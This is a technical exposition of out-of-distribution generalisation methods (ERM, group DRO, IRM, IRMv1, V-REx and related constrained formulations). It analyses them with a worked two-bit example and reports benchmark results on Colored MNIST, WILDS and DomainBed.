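# Out-of-distribution risk terms as constraints in empirical risk minimisation: IRM and V-REx

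## Environments, average loss and loss outside the training distribution

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the study of how machine-learning models perform on data whose statistics differ from those of their training data. The standard training method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses the model with the lowest average loss on the training data, where the loss measures how wrong each prediction is. This works well when future data come from the same source. When they don't, a model with a low average training loss may still rely on patterns that weaken or reverse in the new data. Some methods therefore minimise the average loss only among models that also keep a second quantity small. This quantity is computed from the training data and used as a proxy for the loss on data from unsampled sources. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires one predictor to be optimal in every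 data source, while variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) requires the loss to be nearly equal across sources.

Pneumonia detection from chest X-rays is a well-documented example of the problem. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They scored each network by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without. The AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the two training hospitals and 0.815 on patients from a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai radiographs and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled data. A network trained to identify the hospital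 from the image was correct for more than 99.9% of radiographs from either place. To test whether using the hospital as a shortcut affected performance, the team built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. A tenfold difference in prevalence between the hospitals raised the AUC on new patients from those hospitals, but not on patients from Indiana.

Performance does not always fall this much at a new hospital. Zech and colleagues found a significant drop in three of their five comparisons. A later review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, covers one chest-scan model whose score fell only from 0.91 to 0.90 on external data. Performance still usually declines, though. *Radiomics-Based AI Model to Assist Clinicians in Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* cites a review in which 81% of studies reported lower performance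 on external datasets.

The standard example in this literature is a cow on a beach. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) reported that a commercial image recogniser identified a cow in an alpine pasture with 99% confidence, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included water and seashore and no cow. They then measured the effect with motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. A classifier misidentified 19% of animals at the camera locations it had trained on and 41% at new locations in the same region. Much larger models still made errors of this kind in 2025, when the best vision-language model in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* scored 37.9% on a test built around misleading correlations.

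### Risk and the worst environment

An *environment* is one source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital or one camera; many papers say "domain" instead. Write X for the input, Y for the label, f for the predictor and ℓ for the loss. The *risk* of f in environment e is its expected loss there:

R_e(f) = E_e[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

With equal amounts of data from each training environment, ERM minimises the plain average of the training risks. The goal that Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, set instead is a low *out-of-distribution (OOD) risk*, the highest risk over all environments the model might meet:

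R_OOD(f) = max R_e(f), over all e in E_all

The set E_all contains the training environments and, normally, many more from which there are no data.

The doctoral thesis *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) considers averaging over environments according to how likely each one is, instead of taking the maximum. This would make sense, but people can seldom express their knowledge as a probability distribution over environments, and the resulting integrals are often intractable. ERM is essentially the best anyone can do when the training and test environments are random draws from the same pool, only average performance matters, and nothing else is known about the problem. However, one very noisy environment can dominate the maximum, so two predictors that do equally badly there get the same OOD risk, even if one of them is worse everywhere else.

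Whether a predictor can do well in every environment also depends on which environments E_all contains. If E_all contained a hospital and a copy of that hospital with every diagnosis reversed, no predictor could do well in both. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states that generalising to arbitrary test domains is impossible, so researchers have to assume some structure that the environments share.

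Researchers usually assume that some features, called *invariant features*, have the same relation to the label in every environment. A *spurious feature* is one whose relation to the label changes between environments. A cow's shape is invariant, for example, and the grass behind it is spurious. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine photographs from two countries, with cows on grass 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. That ten-point difference is the evidence that grass is unreliable, and pooling and shuffling the photographs discards it.

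In the cow example, shape always identifies a cow, while grass does so only most of the time, so ERM with unlimited data would learn to use shape, as Arjovsky's thesis points out. The difficulty there comes from finite data and from networks with more parameters than training examples. But when the spurious feature is the better predictor in every training environment, more data from the same environments won't help.

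### The two-bit example

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, study a version of this harder case that is small enough to solve by hand. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The feature X1 equals Y, but with its sign flipped with probability α. It is invariant because α is the same in every environment. The feature X2 also equals Y with random sign flips, but it is spurious because its flip probability, β_e, varies between environments. The flips in X1 and X2 are independent.

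We consider predictors of the form aX1 + bX2 with loss ½(prediction − Y)². The best predictor overall has this form, because reversing the signs of X1, X2 and Y together leaves the distribution unchanged. The best prediction must therefore change sign when both bits do, and every function of two bits with that property can be written as aX1 + bX2.

To get the risk, expand the square. Since X1, X2 and Y are all ±1, their squares equal 1 and only the expected products need working out:

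- E[X1·Y] = (1 − α) − α = 1 − 2α. Call this p.
- E[X2·Y] = 1 − 2β_e. Call this q_e.
- E[X1·X2] = p·q_e, because X1·X2 = (X1·Y)(X2·Y) and the flips are independent.

Putting these in gives

R_e = ½[1 + a² + b² + 2ab·p·q_e − 2ap − 2b·q_e]

Now let α = 0.25, with two training environments at β = 0.1 and β = 0.2. Then p = 0.5, and q_e is 0.8 in one environment and 0.6 in the other. The risk is linear in q_e, so the average risk has the same formula with q_e replaced by its mean, 0.7. Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives

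a + 0.35b = 0.5
0.35a + b = 0.7

The solution is a ≈ 0.291 and b ≈ 0.598, with an average risk of about 0.218. ERM puts about twice as much weight on the spurious feature as on the invariant one because this minimises the average risk.

Now suppose the test environment has β = 0.9, so X2 usually has the wrong sign. Then q_e = −0.8 and the ERM predictor's risk is about 0.985, compared with 0.5 for always predicting zero. The best predictor that uses X1 alone has a = p = 0.5 and b = 0, and its risk is ½(1 − p²) = 0.375. This risk is the same in all environments because every term containing q_e vanishes when b = 0.

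Accuracy shows the same reversal if we take the sign of the prediction as the predicted label. Because b is larger than a, the ERM predictor's label is always the sign of X2. That label is right 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments, or 85% on average, but 10% of the time in the test environment. The sign of X1 is right 75% of the time in both training and test.

The ERM predictor has lower risk than X1 alone in every environment with β below about 0.30, so which predictor is better depends on which environments belong in E_all. In the formula for R_e, the varying q_e appears only in the term −b·q_e(1 − ap). If E_all includes environments where q_e is positive and others where it is negative, then for any nonzero b this term is zero or positive in at least one environment, and the b² term also adds to the risk. The lowest possible OOD risk is then 0.375, at b = 0. But if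 β could never reach 0.5, q_e would always be positive, and some weight on X2 would lower even the worst-case risk. The argument for discarding X2 altogether assumes that its correlation with the label can vanish or reverse, which two training environments with a strongly positive correlation cannot establish.

### Colored MNIST and the benchmark suites

The two-bit example is an abstraction of Colored MNIST, an image task that Arjovsky and colleagues made from the MNIST handwritten digits. They gave digits 0–4 one label and 5–9 the other, then flipped each label with probability 0.25. They coloured each image red or green according to the resulting label, then swapped the colour with probability 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment. The digit's shape corresponds to X1 and its colour to X2, with the same α and β as above.

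A network trained with ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test environment. A network given only grey images reached 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test environment. The first pair is close to the hand-calculated 85% and 10%, and the second is close to 75%. No rule using shape and colour can beat 85% on fresh data from the training environments, so the ERM network's extra two points or so probably come from fitting individual training images.

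Two larger benchmark suites, DomainBed and WILDS, recur in this literature. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, whose first release had seven image-classification datasets with several environments each, nine training algorithms and three procedures for choosing among trained models. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice. These include tissue slides from five hospitals, photographs from 323 wildlife cameras, satellite images, product reviews and computer code.

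Colored MNIST differs from the other six DomainBed datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in those six, the environment changes how the images look but probably gives no information about the correct label. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) similarly distinguishes simple signals that shift strongly, such as colour, from the subtler, high-dimensional shifts typical of DomainBed. Colored MNIST is very similar to the two-bit example, so a method's success on it is weak evidence about how the method will do on the other six datasets.

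### Why the worst training environment is not enough

Since nobody can compute the OOD risk without data from every environment, an obvious substitute is the highest risk among the training environments. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) minimises exactly that:

minimise over f: max R_e(f), over all e in E_train

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) seek a model that does well on any mixture of the training groups. The risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the group risks, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. The worst case over all mixtures is therefore the same as the worst case over single groups, and minimising the highest group risk is enough to achieve their aim.

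The guarantee covers only mixtures of the training environments. In the two-bit example, mixing data with β = 0.1 and β = 0.2 in any proportions gives a β between 0.1 and 0.2, so it cannot produce β = 0.9. For any predictor with positive b and ap below 1, the risk increases with β, so β = 0.2 is the worst training environment only because no training environment has a larger β.

Group DRO can be solved by hand too. Minimising the risk at β = 0.2 alone gives a + 0.3b = 0.5 and 0.3a + b = 0.6, so a ≈ 0.352 and b ≈ 0.495. This predictor's risk is lower at β = 0.1 than at β = 0.2, so it also minimises the maximum of the two risks.

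| Predictor | a | b | Risk at β = 0.1 | Risk at β = 0.2 | Average training risk | Risk at β = 0.9 | Accuracy, training / β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.291 | 0.598 | 0.167 | 0.269 | 0.218 | 0.985 | 85% / 10% |
| Group DRO | 0.352 | 0.495 | 0.182 | 0.264 | 0.223 | 0.834 | 85% / 10% |
| X1 alone | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 75% / 75% |

Group DRO shifts some weight from X2 to X1, but its predictions still always follow X2, and at β = 0.9 its risk is still more than twice that of using X1 alone. Arjovsky's thesis describes this as the difference between interpolating among training environments and extrapolating beyond them. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) gives a stronger guarantee, though still only for interpolation. If the input distribution stays fixed, minimising the maximum training risk also covers environments whose average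 label for each input is a weighted average of the training ones.

The result changes if the groups are chosen differently. Sagawa and colleagues grouped Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, by bird type and background together rather than by source. One group, waterbirds on land, contained 56 of the 4,795 training images, and in it the usual correlation between bird type and background is reversed. Grouping the two-bit example the same way separates the cases where X2 agrees with Y from those where it disagrees, which amounts to having training environments at β = 0 and β = 1. Among predictors of the form aX1 + bX2, group DRO then returns one that uses only X1. But this grouping requires someone who already knows that X2 is the suspect feature and can label it in every example. If each example comes with only the name of its hospital or camera,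 the available evidence against X2 is that its correlation with the label fell from 0.8 to 0.6 between environments while X1's stayed at 0.5, and group DRO has no term that depends on that difference.

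## Minimising average loss subject to a bound

A quantity that does depend on how correlations change between environments can enter training as a constraint. Write θ for the model's adjustable parameters (a and b in the two-bit example) and R̄(θ) for its average training risk. Let g_1, …, g_K be the proxies for OOD risk, called *OOD terms*. The general problem is

minimise over θ: R̄(θ), subject to g_k(θ) ≤ ε_k for every k

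The number ε_k is the *constraint level*, the largest value of g_k that the problem allows. The models that meet every level form the *feasible set*, and the solution is the feasible model with the lowest average risk. A constraint is *active* if g_k equals ε_k at the solution. If the ERM model meets every level, it is the solution and the constraints have no effect. Lowering ε_k can only remove models from the feasible set, so the lowest achievable average risk rises or stays the same.

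If the levels are too tight, no model can satisfy all the constraints. One remedy is to add slack to each level and penalise that slack, as in *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024), which bounds a forecaster's error separately at each future time step. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) uses a squared penalty. Each constraint then gets slack in proportion to its multiplier, which is roughly how much the average loss would fall per unit of loosening.

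A feasible set can also contain only useless models. In the two-bit example, always predicting zero has a risk of 0.5 in every environment, so it meets any bound on differences between environments. Kamath and colleagues took three environments with α = 0.25 and β = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, then shifted the flip probabilities by at most 0.005 to imitate sampling error. A simplified version of the IRM constraint selected an invariant predictor before the shift and the zero predictor after it. A bound slightly above zero would make the useful predictor feasible again, because it violates the exact constraint only slightly.

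*Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) argues that feasibility often matters more than performance, since an accurate classifier that fails a fairness requirement is of no practical use. This argument is weaker for OOD terms, which are kept small only to reduce risk in unseen environments. Slightly exceeding the bound therefore matters only if it raises that risk.

### Risk, optimality and spread

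The simplest quantity to bound is the risk in each training environment. If nobody knows what level to ask for, the level itself can be the thing to minimise:

minimise over θ and t: t, subject to R_e(θ) ≤ t for every e in E_train

At the solution, t equals the highest training risk, so this is group DRO. *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights* (2026) uses this form to compute the exact optimum with a standard convex solver. This works because each group's squared error is a convex quadratic in the parameters. The two-bit risks are also convex quadratics in the parameters.

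In the two-bit example, the lowest possible t is 0.264 and the ERM predictor's highest training risk is 0.269. A fixed bound on risk therefore changes the ERM solution only if it lies between these values. No predictor satisfies a bound below 0.264, and ERM remains the solution for any bound of 0.269 or more. The predictor that uses X1 alone is never selected by a bound on training risk, because it becomes feasible only at 0.375, where ERM is already the solution.

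IRM instead bounds how far a single classifier is from optimal in each environment, given the features the model has extracted. One way to measure this is the *shortfall*, which is the risk in an environment minus the lowest risk any classifier could reach there from the same features. With both bits available, the best weights (a, b) are about (0.21, 0.71) at β = 0.1 and (0.35, 0.49) at β = 0.2, so no single pair of weights has zero shortfall in both environments. With X1 alone, a = 0.5 is best in both.

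V-REx bounds the spread of the risks, however high or low they are. The three quantities rank the predictors differently:

| Predictor | Highest training risk | Largest shortfall | Gap between training risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.269 | 0.006 | 0.102 |
| Group DRO | 0.264 | 0.022 | 0.082 |
| X1 alone | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |

Group DRO has a smaller gap than ERM but a larger shortfall, because it gives up accuracy at β = 0.1 to improve at β = 0.2. ERM's shortfall is so small that it would satisfy the constraint even at a level of 0.01.

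On Colored MNIST, the choice of quantity made a large difference. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) reports test accuracies of 27.9% for ERM, 29.0% for group DRO, 69.7% for IRM and 71.6% for V-REx, against 72.1% for a network trained on grey images. IRM and V-REx were penalties added to the loss after a period of ordinary ERM training. When training began from random weights instead, they reached only 52.5% and 55.2%.

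The same team's own method sets a bound on risk, which comes close to a bound on the spread of risks when it must hold in nearly all environments. They assume that training and test environments are random draws from one pool, and look for the predictor with the smallest t such that its risk is at most t in, say, 90% of environments. To estimate t from a few training risks, they fit a smooth distribution whose upper tail extends beyond the largest one. As the required percentage approaches 100, the estimate depends mostly on this tail. A wider spread of risks gives a longer tail, so the method increasingly favours predictors whose risks are equal across environments.

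### Model-Based Domain Generalization

In *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021) start from the OOD risk and add assumptions that turn the maximum over environments into a constraint. They assume that each image has an underlying version X, and that a function G turns X into the image recorded in environment e, G(X, e). For tissue slides, X would be the cells, and G would add one hospital's stain and lighting. They also assume that the environment does not affect how likely each label is for a given underlying image, just as the stain does not affect whether a cluster of cells contains a tumour.

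They then require the prediction to stay the same when the environment changes:

f(x) = f(G(x, e)) for almost every x and every e in E_all

A predictor that satisfies this constraint has the same risk in every environment, so the maximum over E_all disappears and one ordinary risk is left to minimise subject to the constraint. If the class of predictors is rich enough, searching only among such predictors does not raise the lowest achievable worst-case risk, because under the two assumptions the best prediction for x is also the best one for G(x, e). When f is a neural network, the problem is *semi-infinite*, meaning that finitely many weights have to satisfy infinitely many constraints.

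In the two-bit example, the equivalent requirement is that changing X2 must not change the prediction. This forces b = 0, so the solution is the predictor that uses X1 alone. However, the example violates the second assumption, because the probability of each label given both bits depends on the environment. Colored MNIST violates it for the same reason, as Robey and colleagues acknowledge.

Exact equality is too strict to enforce on a network. The relaxed problem requires only that the average distance between f(X) and f(G(X, e)) be at most ε in each environment. Its *dual* gives each constraint a multiplier, which rises while the constraint fails and falls once it holds. Let P* be the lowest risk in the exact problem and D* the value of the dual that a computer can solve, with N samples and only the training environments. The main theorem states that, with high probability,

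|P* − D*| ≤ L·ε + k·ν·(1 + ‖λ‖) + O(√(log N / N))

Here L measures how fast the lowest risk changes with ε, k is a constant, ν is the network class's error in approximating an arbitrary predictor, and ‖λ‖ is the size of the multipliers for a slightly tightened version of the problem. The gap is small if the level is tight, the network is flexible and the sample is large. But the theorem assumes G is known, and no term in the bound depends on the number of training environments or how representative they are.

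G is unknown in practice, so Robey and colleagues approximated it with an image-translation network trained on the training environments. The network separates an image's content from its style and can redraw the content in a new style. Their algorithm compares the prediction for each image with the prediction for a restyled copy, and uses a single multiplier for all environments.

On Camelyon17, the tissue-slide dataset in WILDS, this method reached 94.8% accuracy at an unseen hospital, compared with 73.3% for ERM and 60.9% for IRM. On Colored MNIST with the colours reversed, it reached 63.5%, while the best of 14 other methods reached 23.1%. Adding the restyled images to the training data without the constraint gave 22.5%, so most of that gain came from the constraint.

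The gains were much smaller elsewhere. Accuracy on satellite images rose from 51.3% to 52.3%. On PACS, a set of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, average accuracy rose from 83.0% to 85.6%. It rose about ten points on sketches but fell nearly three on paintings. The method seems to help most when restyling reproduces the actual shift, such as a different stain or digit colour.

### Set-valued predictions

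Another way to meet a bound in every environment is to let the model give more than one answer. Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, train predictors that output a set of labels. For every label y and training environment e, they require the set to miss y in at most a fraction ε of the cases where y is correct:

minimise the average set size, subject to P_e[y not in the set | Y = y] ≤ ε for every y and every e in E_train

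This formulation bounds the risk in each environment and minimises the size of the prediction set instead of the average risk. Some predictor always satisfies the bound, because a set containing every label always includes the correct one, but a stricter bound requires larger, less informative sets.

With ε = 0.1 in the two-bit example, following X2 alone breaks the bound because it misses 20% of labels at β = 0.2. The smallest sets that meet the bound contain one label when X1 and X2 agree and both labels when they disagree. This rule misses only when both bits are wrong, which happens 2.5% of the time at β = 0.1 and 5% at β = 0.2, and the average set has 1.325 labels. At β = 0.9 it misses 22.5% of labels, which breaks the bound but is far below the 90% error rate from following X2.

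Tsibulsky and colleagues tested a neural-network version on WILDS data, aiming to find at least 90% of the cases of each label in each environment. They compared it with ERM and with a simpler method that calibrates a threshold in each training environment and includes a label if its score passes any of these thresholds.

| Dataset (environments) | ERM: share of unseen environments on target | Constrained sets: share on target / typical set size | Thresholds: share on target / typical set size |
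|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides (patients) | 63% | 71% / 1.05 | 93% / 1.79 |
| Satellite images (region and year) | 8% | 72% / 1.10 | 43% / 1.17 |
| Wildlife photographs (cameras) | 71% | 82% / 1.01 | 86% / 2.00 |

The constrained method kept its sets close to one label, but it still missed the target in 18% to 29% of unseen environments. Its gain over ERM on tissue slides was also within the variation between runs. The threshold method did better on tissue slides mainly because it often included both of the two possible labels, with a typical set size of 1.79.

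### From a small training term to a low OOD risk

A small risk term in training implies a low OOD risk only if the training environments vary the features that will shift, and the test shift is of the same kind. The term also has to capture that variation, and the bound on the term has to hold beyond the sampled data.

If a spurious feature has the same relationship to the label in every training environment, no term can detect that it is spurious. Suppose both training environments in the two-bit example had β = 0.1. X2 would then look as invariant as X1, and the ERM predictor would have zero shortfall and zero gap, but its risk at β = 0.9 would be about 1.18.

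Even when the training environments vary, there may be too few of them for the IRM constraint to exclude spurious features. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed a linear model with multiple spurious feature dimensions. If there are more training environments than spurious dimensions, then under mild conditions every useful predictor that meets the constraint ignores the spurious features. If there are only as many environments as spurious dimensions, or fewer, some combination of spurious features has the same best coefficient in every training environment. A predictor that uses this combination can satisfy the constraint and have lower training risk than the best invariant predictor, so minimising the average risk favours it.

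Colored MNIST has one spurious feature and two training environments, which is enough by this count. But Eastwood and colleagues point out that five standard DomainBed datasets have only four or six environments each. Natural images could easily contain more spurious dimensions than that. Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee for IRM that requires a number of environments proportional to the number of parameters in the representation. They called this requirement pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments.

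Even with well-chosen training environments, the test environment may change something that stayed fixed in training. If α rose to 0.75 at test time, X1 would usually have the wrong sign. The predictor that uses only X1 would then have a risk of 0.875, despite zero shortfall and zero gap in training.

Kamath and colleagues studied when an invariance seen in training must extend to new environments. They described environments as points along a path and showed that continuity is not enough, by constructing a continuous path on which training on every environment in the first quarter still fails to identify the predictors that are invariant along the rest. If the path is *analytic*, meaning that any short stretch of it determines the whole, then almost any two environments are enough for the original IRM constraint to identify the invariant predictors. The two-bit environments with fixed α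 form an analytic path, but it is much harder to know whether a collection of real hospitals does.

A term can also fail to capture variation that is present in the data. In the two-bit example, the bound on training risk fails in this way and never selects X1 alone. The simplified IRM constraint can fail too. With α = 0.1 and training environments at β = 0.2 and 0.25, Kamath and colleagues found that it selects a predictor with risk 0.38 at β = 0.9, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for X1 alone.

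Rosenfeld and colleagues give a more general example for non-linear models. They construct a predictor that uses only invariant features near the training data and all features everywhere else. Its IRM penalty is tiny because almost no training examples are far from the bulk of that data. In a sufficiently different test environment almost every example is, so the predictor behaves like ERM, and its error rate can exceed 97% if the spurious correlations have reversed. The construction proves that the penalty allows such predictors, but not that training would find one.

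Finally, the bound must hold beyond the data used to check it. More examples from each environment improve the estimate of that environment's risk, but estimating how often a new environment will violate the bound requires more environments. For linear set-valued predictors with two or more features, Tsibulsky and colleagues prove that no number of training environments gives a general guarantee without assumptions about how environments differ. A finite number is enough if the features for each label follow a normal distribution whose covariance has the same shape in every environment. That number grows with the number of features and with the square of the number of labels.

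An environment can also change after training, as when a hospital's patients change. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by replacing each group's risk with the worst risk over all distributions within a set distance of that group's data. This covers sampling error and modest drift, but the user must still choose the distance. *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026) bounds the test risk by the training risk plus two terms, one for sampling error and one for the distance between the training and test distributions. More data shrinks the sampling term, but training cannot reduce the distance term, because it depends on environments with no training data.

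## The IRM constraint: one predictor optimal in every environment

IRM splits a model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. (The literature calls w a classifier even when it outputs a number.) The problem Arjovsky and colleagues set is

minimise over Φ and w: the sum of R_e(w∘Φ) over e in E_train

subject to: w minimises R_e(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every e in E_train

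Here w∘Φ is the whole predictor, which applies Φ and then w. The constraint requires zero shortfall in every training environment. Summing the risks instead of averaging them doesn't change the solution.

With squared loss, the best classifier outputs the average label for each feature value. The constraint therefore holds exactly when each feature value has the same average label in every environment where it occurs. In the original two-bit example, the average label at X1 = 1 is 0.5 in both training environments, but the average at X1 = 1 and X2 = −1 is −0.5 in one and about −0.14 in the other.

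Kamath and colleagues prove that, in the two-bit example, any two different values of β leave only two feasible predictors: the zero predictor and the best predictor that uses X1 alone. The second has lower risk, so IRM selects it.

### From the exact problem to IRMv1

The exact problem is hard to solve because every constraint contains its own optimisation. Whenever Φ changes, the best classifier in each environment changes too. Arjovsky and colleagues simplified the problem in several steps, some of which lose more of the original problem than others.

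"Invariant Risk Minimization" first replaces the constraints with a penalty, λ·D(w, Φ, e), where D measures how far w is from optimal in environment e and λ is a fixed penalty weight. The solution is then no longer guaranteed to satisfy the constraints, because lower risk can offset a nonzero penalty.

They then restricted w to linear classifiers. With squared loss, the best linear classifier in an environment has a formula. The squared distance between w and that classifier is an obvious choice for D but a bad one, because it can grow as the representation approaches the invariant one. Suppose the features in the two-bit example are X1 and c·X2, and w is (0.5, 0), which ignores the second feature. At β = 0.1 the best weights on the two bits are about (0.21, 0.71), so the best classifier on these features is (0.21, 0.71/c). As c shrinks towards zero, 0.71/c and the distance grow without limit.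 The distance drops to zero only at exactly c = 0, so a model that reduced c in small steps would get a larger penalty at each step before reaching zero.

The remedy is to penalise the squared length of the gradient of the risk with respect to w. In this example, the penalty at β = 0.1 is 0.36c², which falls smoothly to zero as c does. For a linear classifier and squared loss, the gradient is zero exactly when w is the best linear classifier, so replacing the optimality condition with a zero gradient adds no further approximation. But the penalty is not convex in Φ, so the result of training can depend on the initialisation.

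However, a model could shrink its penalty to almost nothing without becoming any more invariant. Multiplying all the features by a small number γ and dividing w by γ leaves every prediction unchanged but multiplies the gradient by γ. Arjovsky and colleagues prevented this by fixing w at a constant value and training only Φ. This does not rule out any useful predictor, because Φ can absorb any rescaling.

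The last simplification is to make w a single number. For a linear predictor with weight vector v, they prove that some linear representation and some classifier optimal in every environment produce v if and only if

v · ∇R_e(v) = 0 for every e

This condition holds when scaling the prediction slightly up or down would not reduce the risk. The representation can therefore have one output, with w fixed at 1. Kamath and colleagues show that exactly the same predictors satisfy this scalar constraint and the constraint with linear classifiers, even when Φ is non-linear. The earlier restriction from arbitrary classifiers to linear ones does weaken the constraint, because a predictor can satisfy the linear version but not the full one.

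The scalar condition makes sense for any differentiable loss, which gives *IRMv1*:

minimise over Φ: the sum over e in E_train of R_e(Φ) + λ·[d/dw R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1]²

Φ is now the entire predictor, and w is a dummy scale used only to take the derivative. If the model has several outputs, w multiplies all of them.

The penalty is often small. For the ERM predictor in the two-bit example, the derivative is about −0.042 at β = 0.1 and 0.042 at β = 0.2, so each squared term is about 0.0018, compared with an average risk of 0.218. The weight λ therefore has to be large to have much effect, and the original Colored MNIST experiments used values between 100 and one million.

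Squaring a noisy estimate of the derivative overestimates the penalty on average. Arjovsky and colleagues instead multiply the derivatives from two separate random batches of the same environment. The noise in the two batches is independent, so the product is correct on average.

### A spurious solution to the scalar constraint

Arjovsky and colleagues noticed that the linear test could accept a predictor that is not invariant, such as one whose representation always outputs zero, if the average label is not zero. The risk term would rule that one out, but they left open whether other non-invariant predictors could be accepted under both terms. In the two-bit example, this does happen for some values of α.

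For the predictor aX1 + bX2, setting the derivative with respect to w to zero at w = 1 gives

a² + b² + 2ab·p·q_e − ap − b·q_e = 0

Subtract this equation for one environment from the same equation for another. Everything without q_e cancels, and since the two values of q_e differ, what remains is

b(2ap − 1) = 0

If b = 0, the original equation becomes a² = ap, so a is either 0 or p. These are the zero predictor and X1 alone. If b is not zero, then a = 1/(2p). The two terms containing q_e now cancel in the original equation too, leaving

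b² = ½ − 1/(4p²)

This has a real, nonzero solution only if p² is greater than ½, which means α is below about 0.146 or above about 0.854. Kamath and colleagues found the problem numerically and credit this derivation to Léon Bottou, who co-wrote the IRM paper.

With α = 0.25, as in Colored MNIST, the extra solutions don't exist and the scalar constraint selects X1 alone, just as the exact one does. With α = 0.1 they do exist. Suppose the training environments have β = 0.11 and 0.4:

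| Predictor | a | b | Risk at β = 0.11 | Risk at β = 0.4 | Average training risk | Risk at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.718 | 0.208 | 0.136 | 0.187 | 0.162 | 0.276 |
| Spurious solution | 0.625 | 0.331 | 0.121 | 0.217 | 0.169 | 0.382 |
| X1 alone | 0.8 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The spurious solution and the predictor that uses only X1 both satisfy the scalar constraint exactly. The spurious solution has the lower average risk, so it is the solution to the constrained problem. Compared with ERM, it puts more weight on X2 and has a higher risk at β = 0.9.

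It passes because its errors cancel. It predicts 0.956 when both bits are 1, and 0.294 when X1 = 1 and X2 = −1. At β = 0.4 the correct averages are 0.862 and 0.714, so the first prediction is too high and the second too low. Scaling both up would worsen the first and improve the second by equal amounts, so the derivative is zero. At β = 0.11 the correct averages are 0.973 and 0.053, so the first prediction is too low and the second too high, and the errors cancel again. A non-linear classifier could correct the two predictions separately, but it would need different corrections in each environment, so this predictor violates the exact IRM constraint.

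Adding training environments doesn't remove the spurious solution, because its equations no longer contain q_e and it satisfies the constraint at every β. More environments can only change which feasible predictor has the lowest average risk. For α = 0.1, this is the spurious solution when the average β is below about 0.29, X1 alone when it is between about 0.29 and 0.71, and a mirror-image solution with negative b when it is higher. The spurious solution's risk differs between environments (0.121 and 0.217 here), so a bound on the spread of risks can exclude it.

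The spurious solutions change the size of the predictions but not their sign. In every one of them, a is larger in magnitude than b, so the predicted label follows X1, and all three predictors in the table are right 90% of the time at any β. The error therefore matters to anyone who uses the output to estimate how likely each label is, but not to someone who needs only the label.

Kamath and colleagues found a similar failure with logistic loss for α below 0.077. They also trained networks on a version of Colored MNIST with α = 0.1 and β = 0.2 and 0.25. IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss there, although IRMv1 had clearly done better in the original setting with α = 0.25. According to the exact solutions, IRMv1 should do worse than ERM in the new setting, so imperfect training seems to have hidden part of the failure.

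### When the exact constraint gives the lowest OOD risk

The spurious solution is a fault of the linear version. For the exact problem, Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a positive result. They split the input into X1 and X2, which can now have many dimensions, and let E_all contain every distribution in which the label has one fixed relation to X1. X2 can depend on X1 and the label in any way at all. They then prove that every solution of the exact IRM problem has the lowest possible OOD risk, under four conditions:

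- Any continuous representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across E_all.
- The training environments together cover all values of X1.
- The feature space has more dimensions than X1.
- For squared loss, the density of the label given X1 is continuous. For classification with cross-entropy loss, at least two labels are possible at every value of X1.

One of the proof's two main parts shows that predicting the label from X1 alone minimises OOD risk. For every environment, E_all also contains a version in which X2 is independent of both X1 and the label. X2 doesn't help predict the label there, so no predictor can beat the best one based on X1 alone.

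The other part shows that an invariant representation must ignore X2. Suppose Φ changed with X2 at some value of X1. E_all contains an environment in which X2 takes one value for some labels and another value for the rest, and a second with those values swapped. The same feature value would then correspond to different labels in the two environments, so Φ would not be invariant.

The last three conditions are fairly mild. A designer can choose a large feature space, and the 25% label noise in Colored MNIST makes both labels possible for every digit. The condition on invariance is much harder to meet or check, and Toyota and Fukumizu leave open which training environments satisfy it in their general setting. They also define invariance by the whole distribution of the label given the features, whereas the original constraint uses only the average. Since the theorem concerns exact solutions,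 it gives no guarantee for IRMv1.

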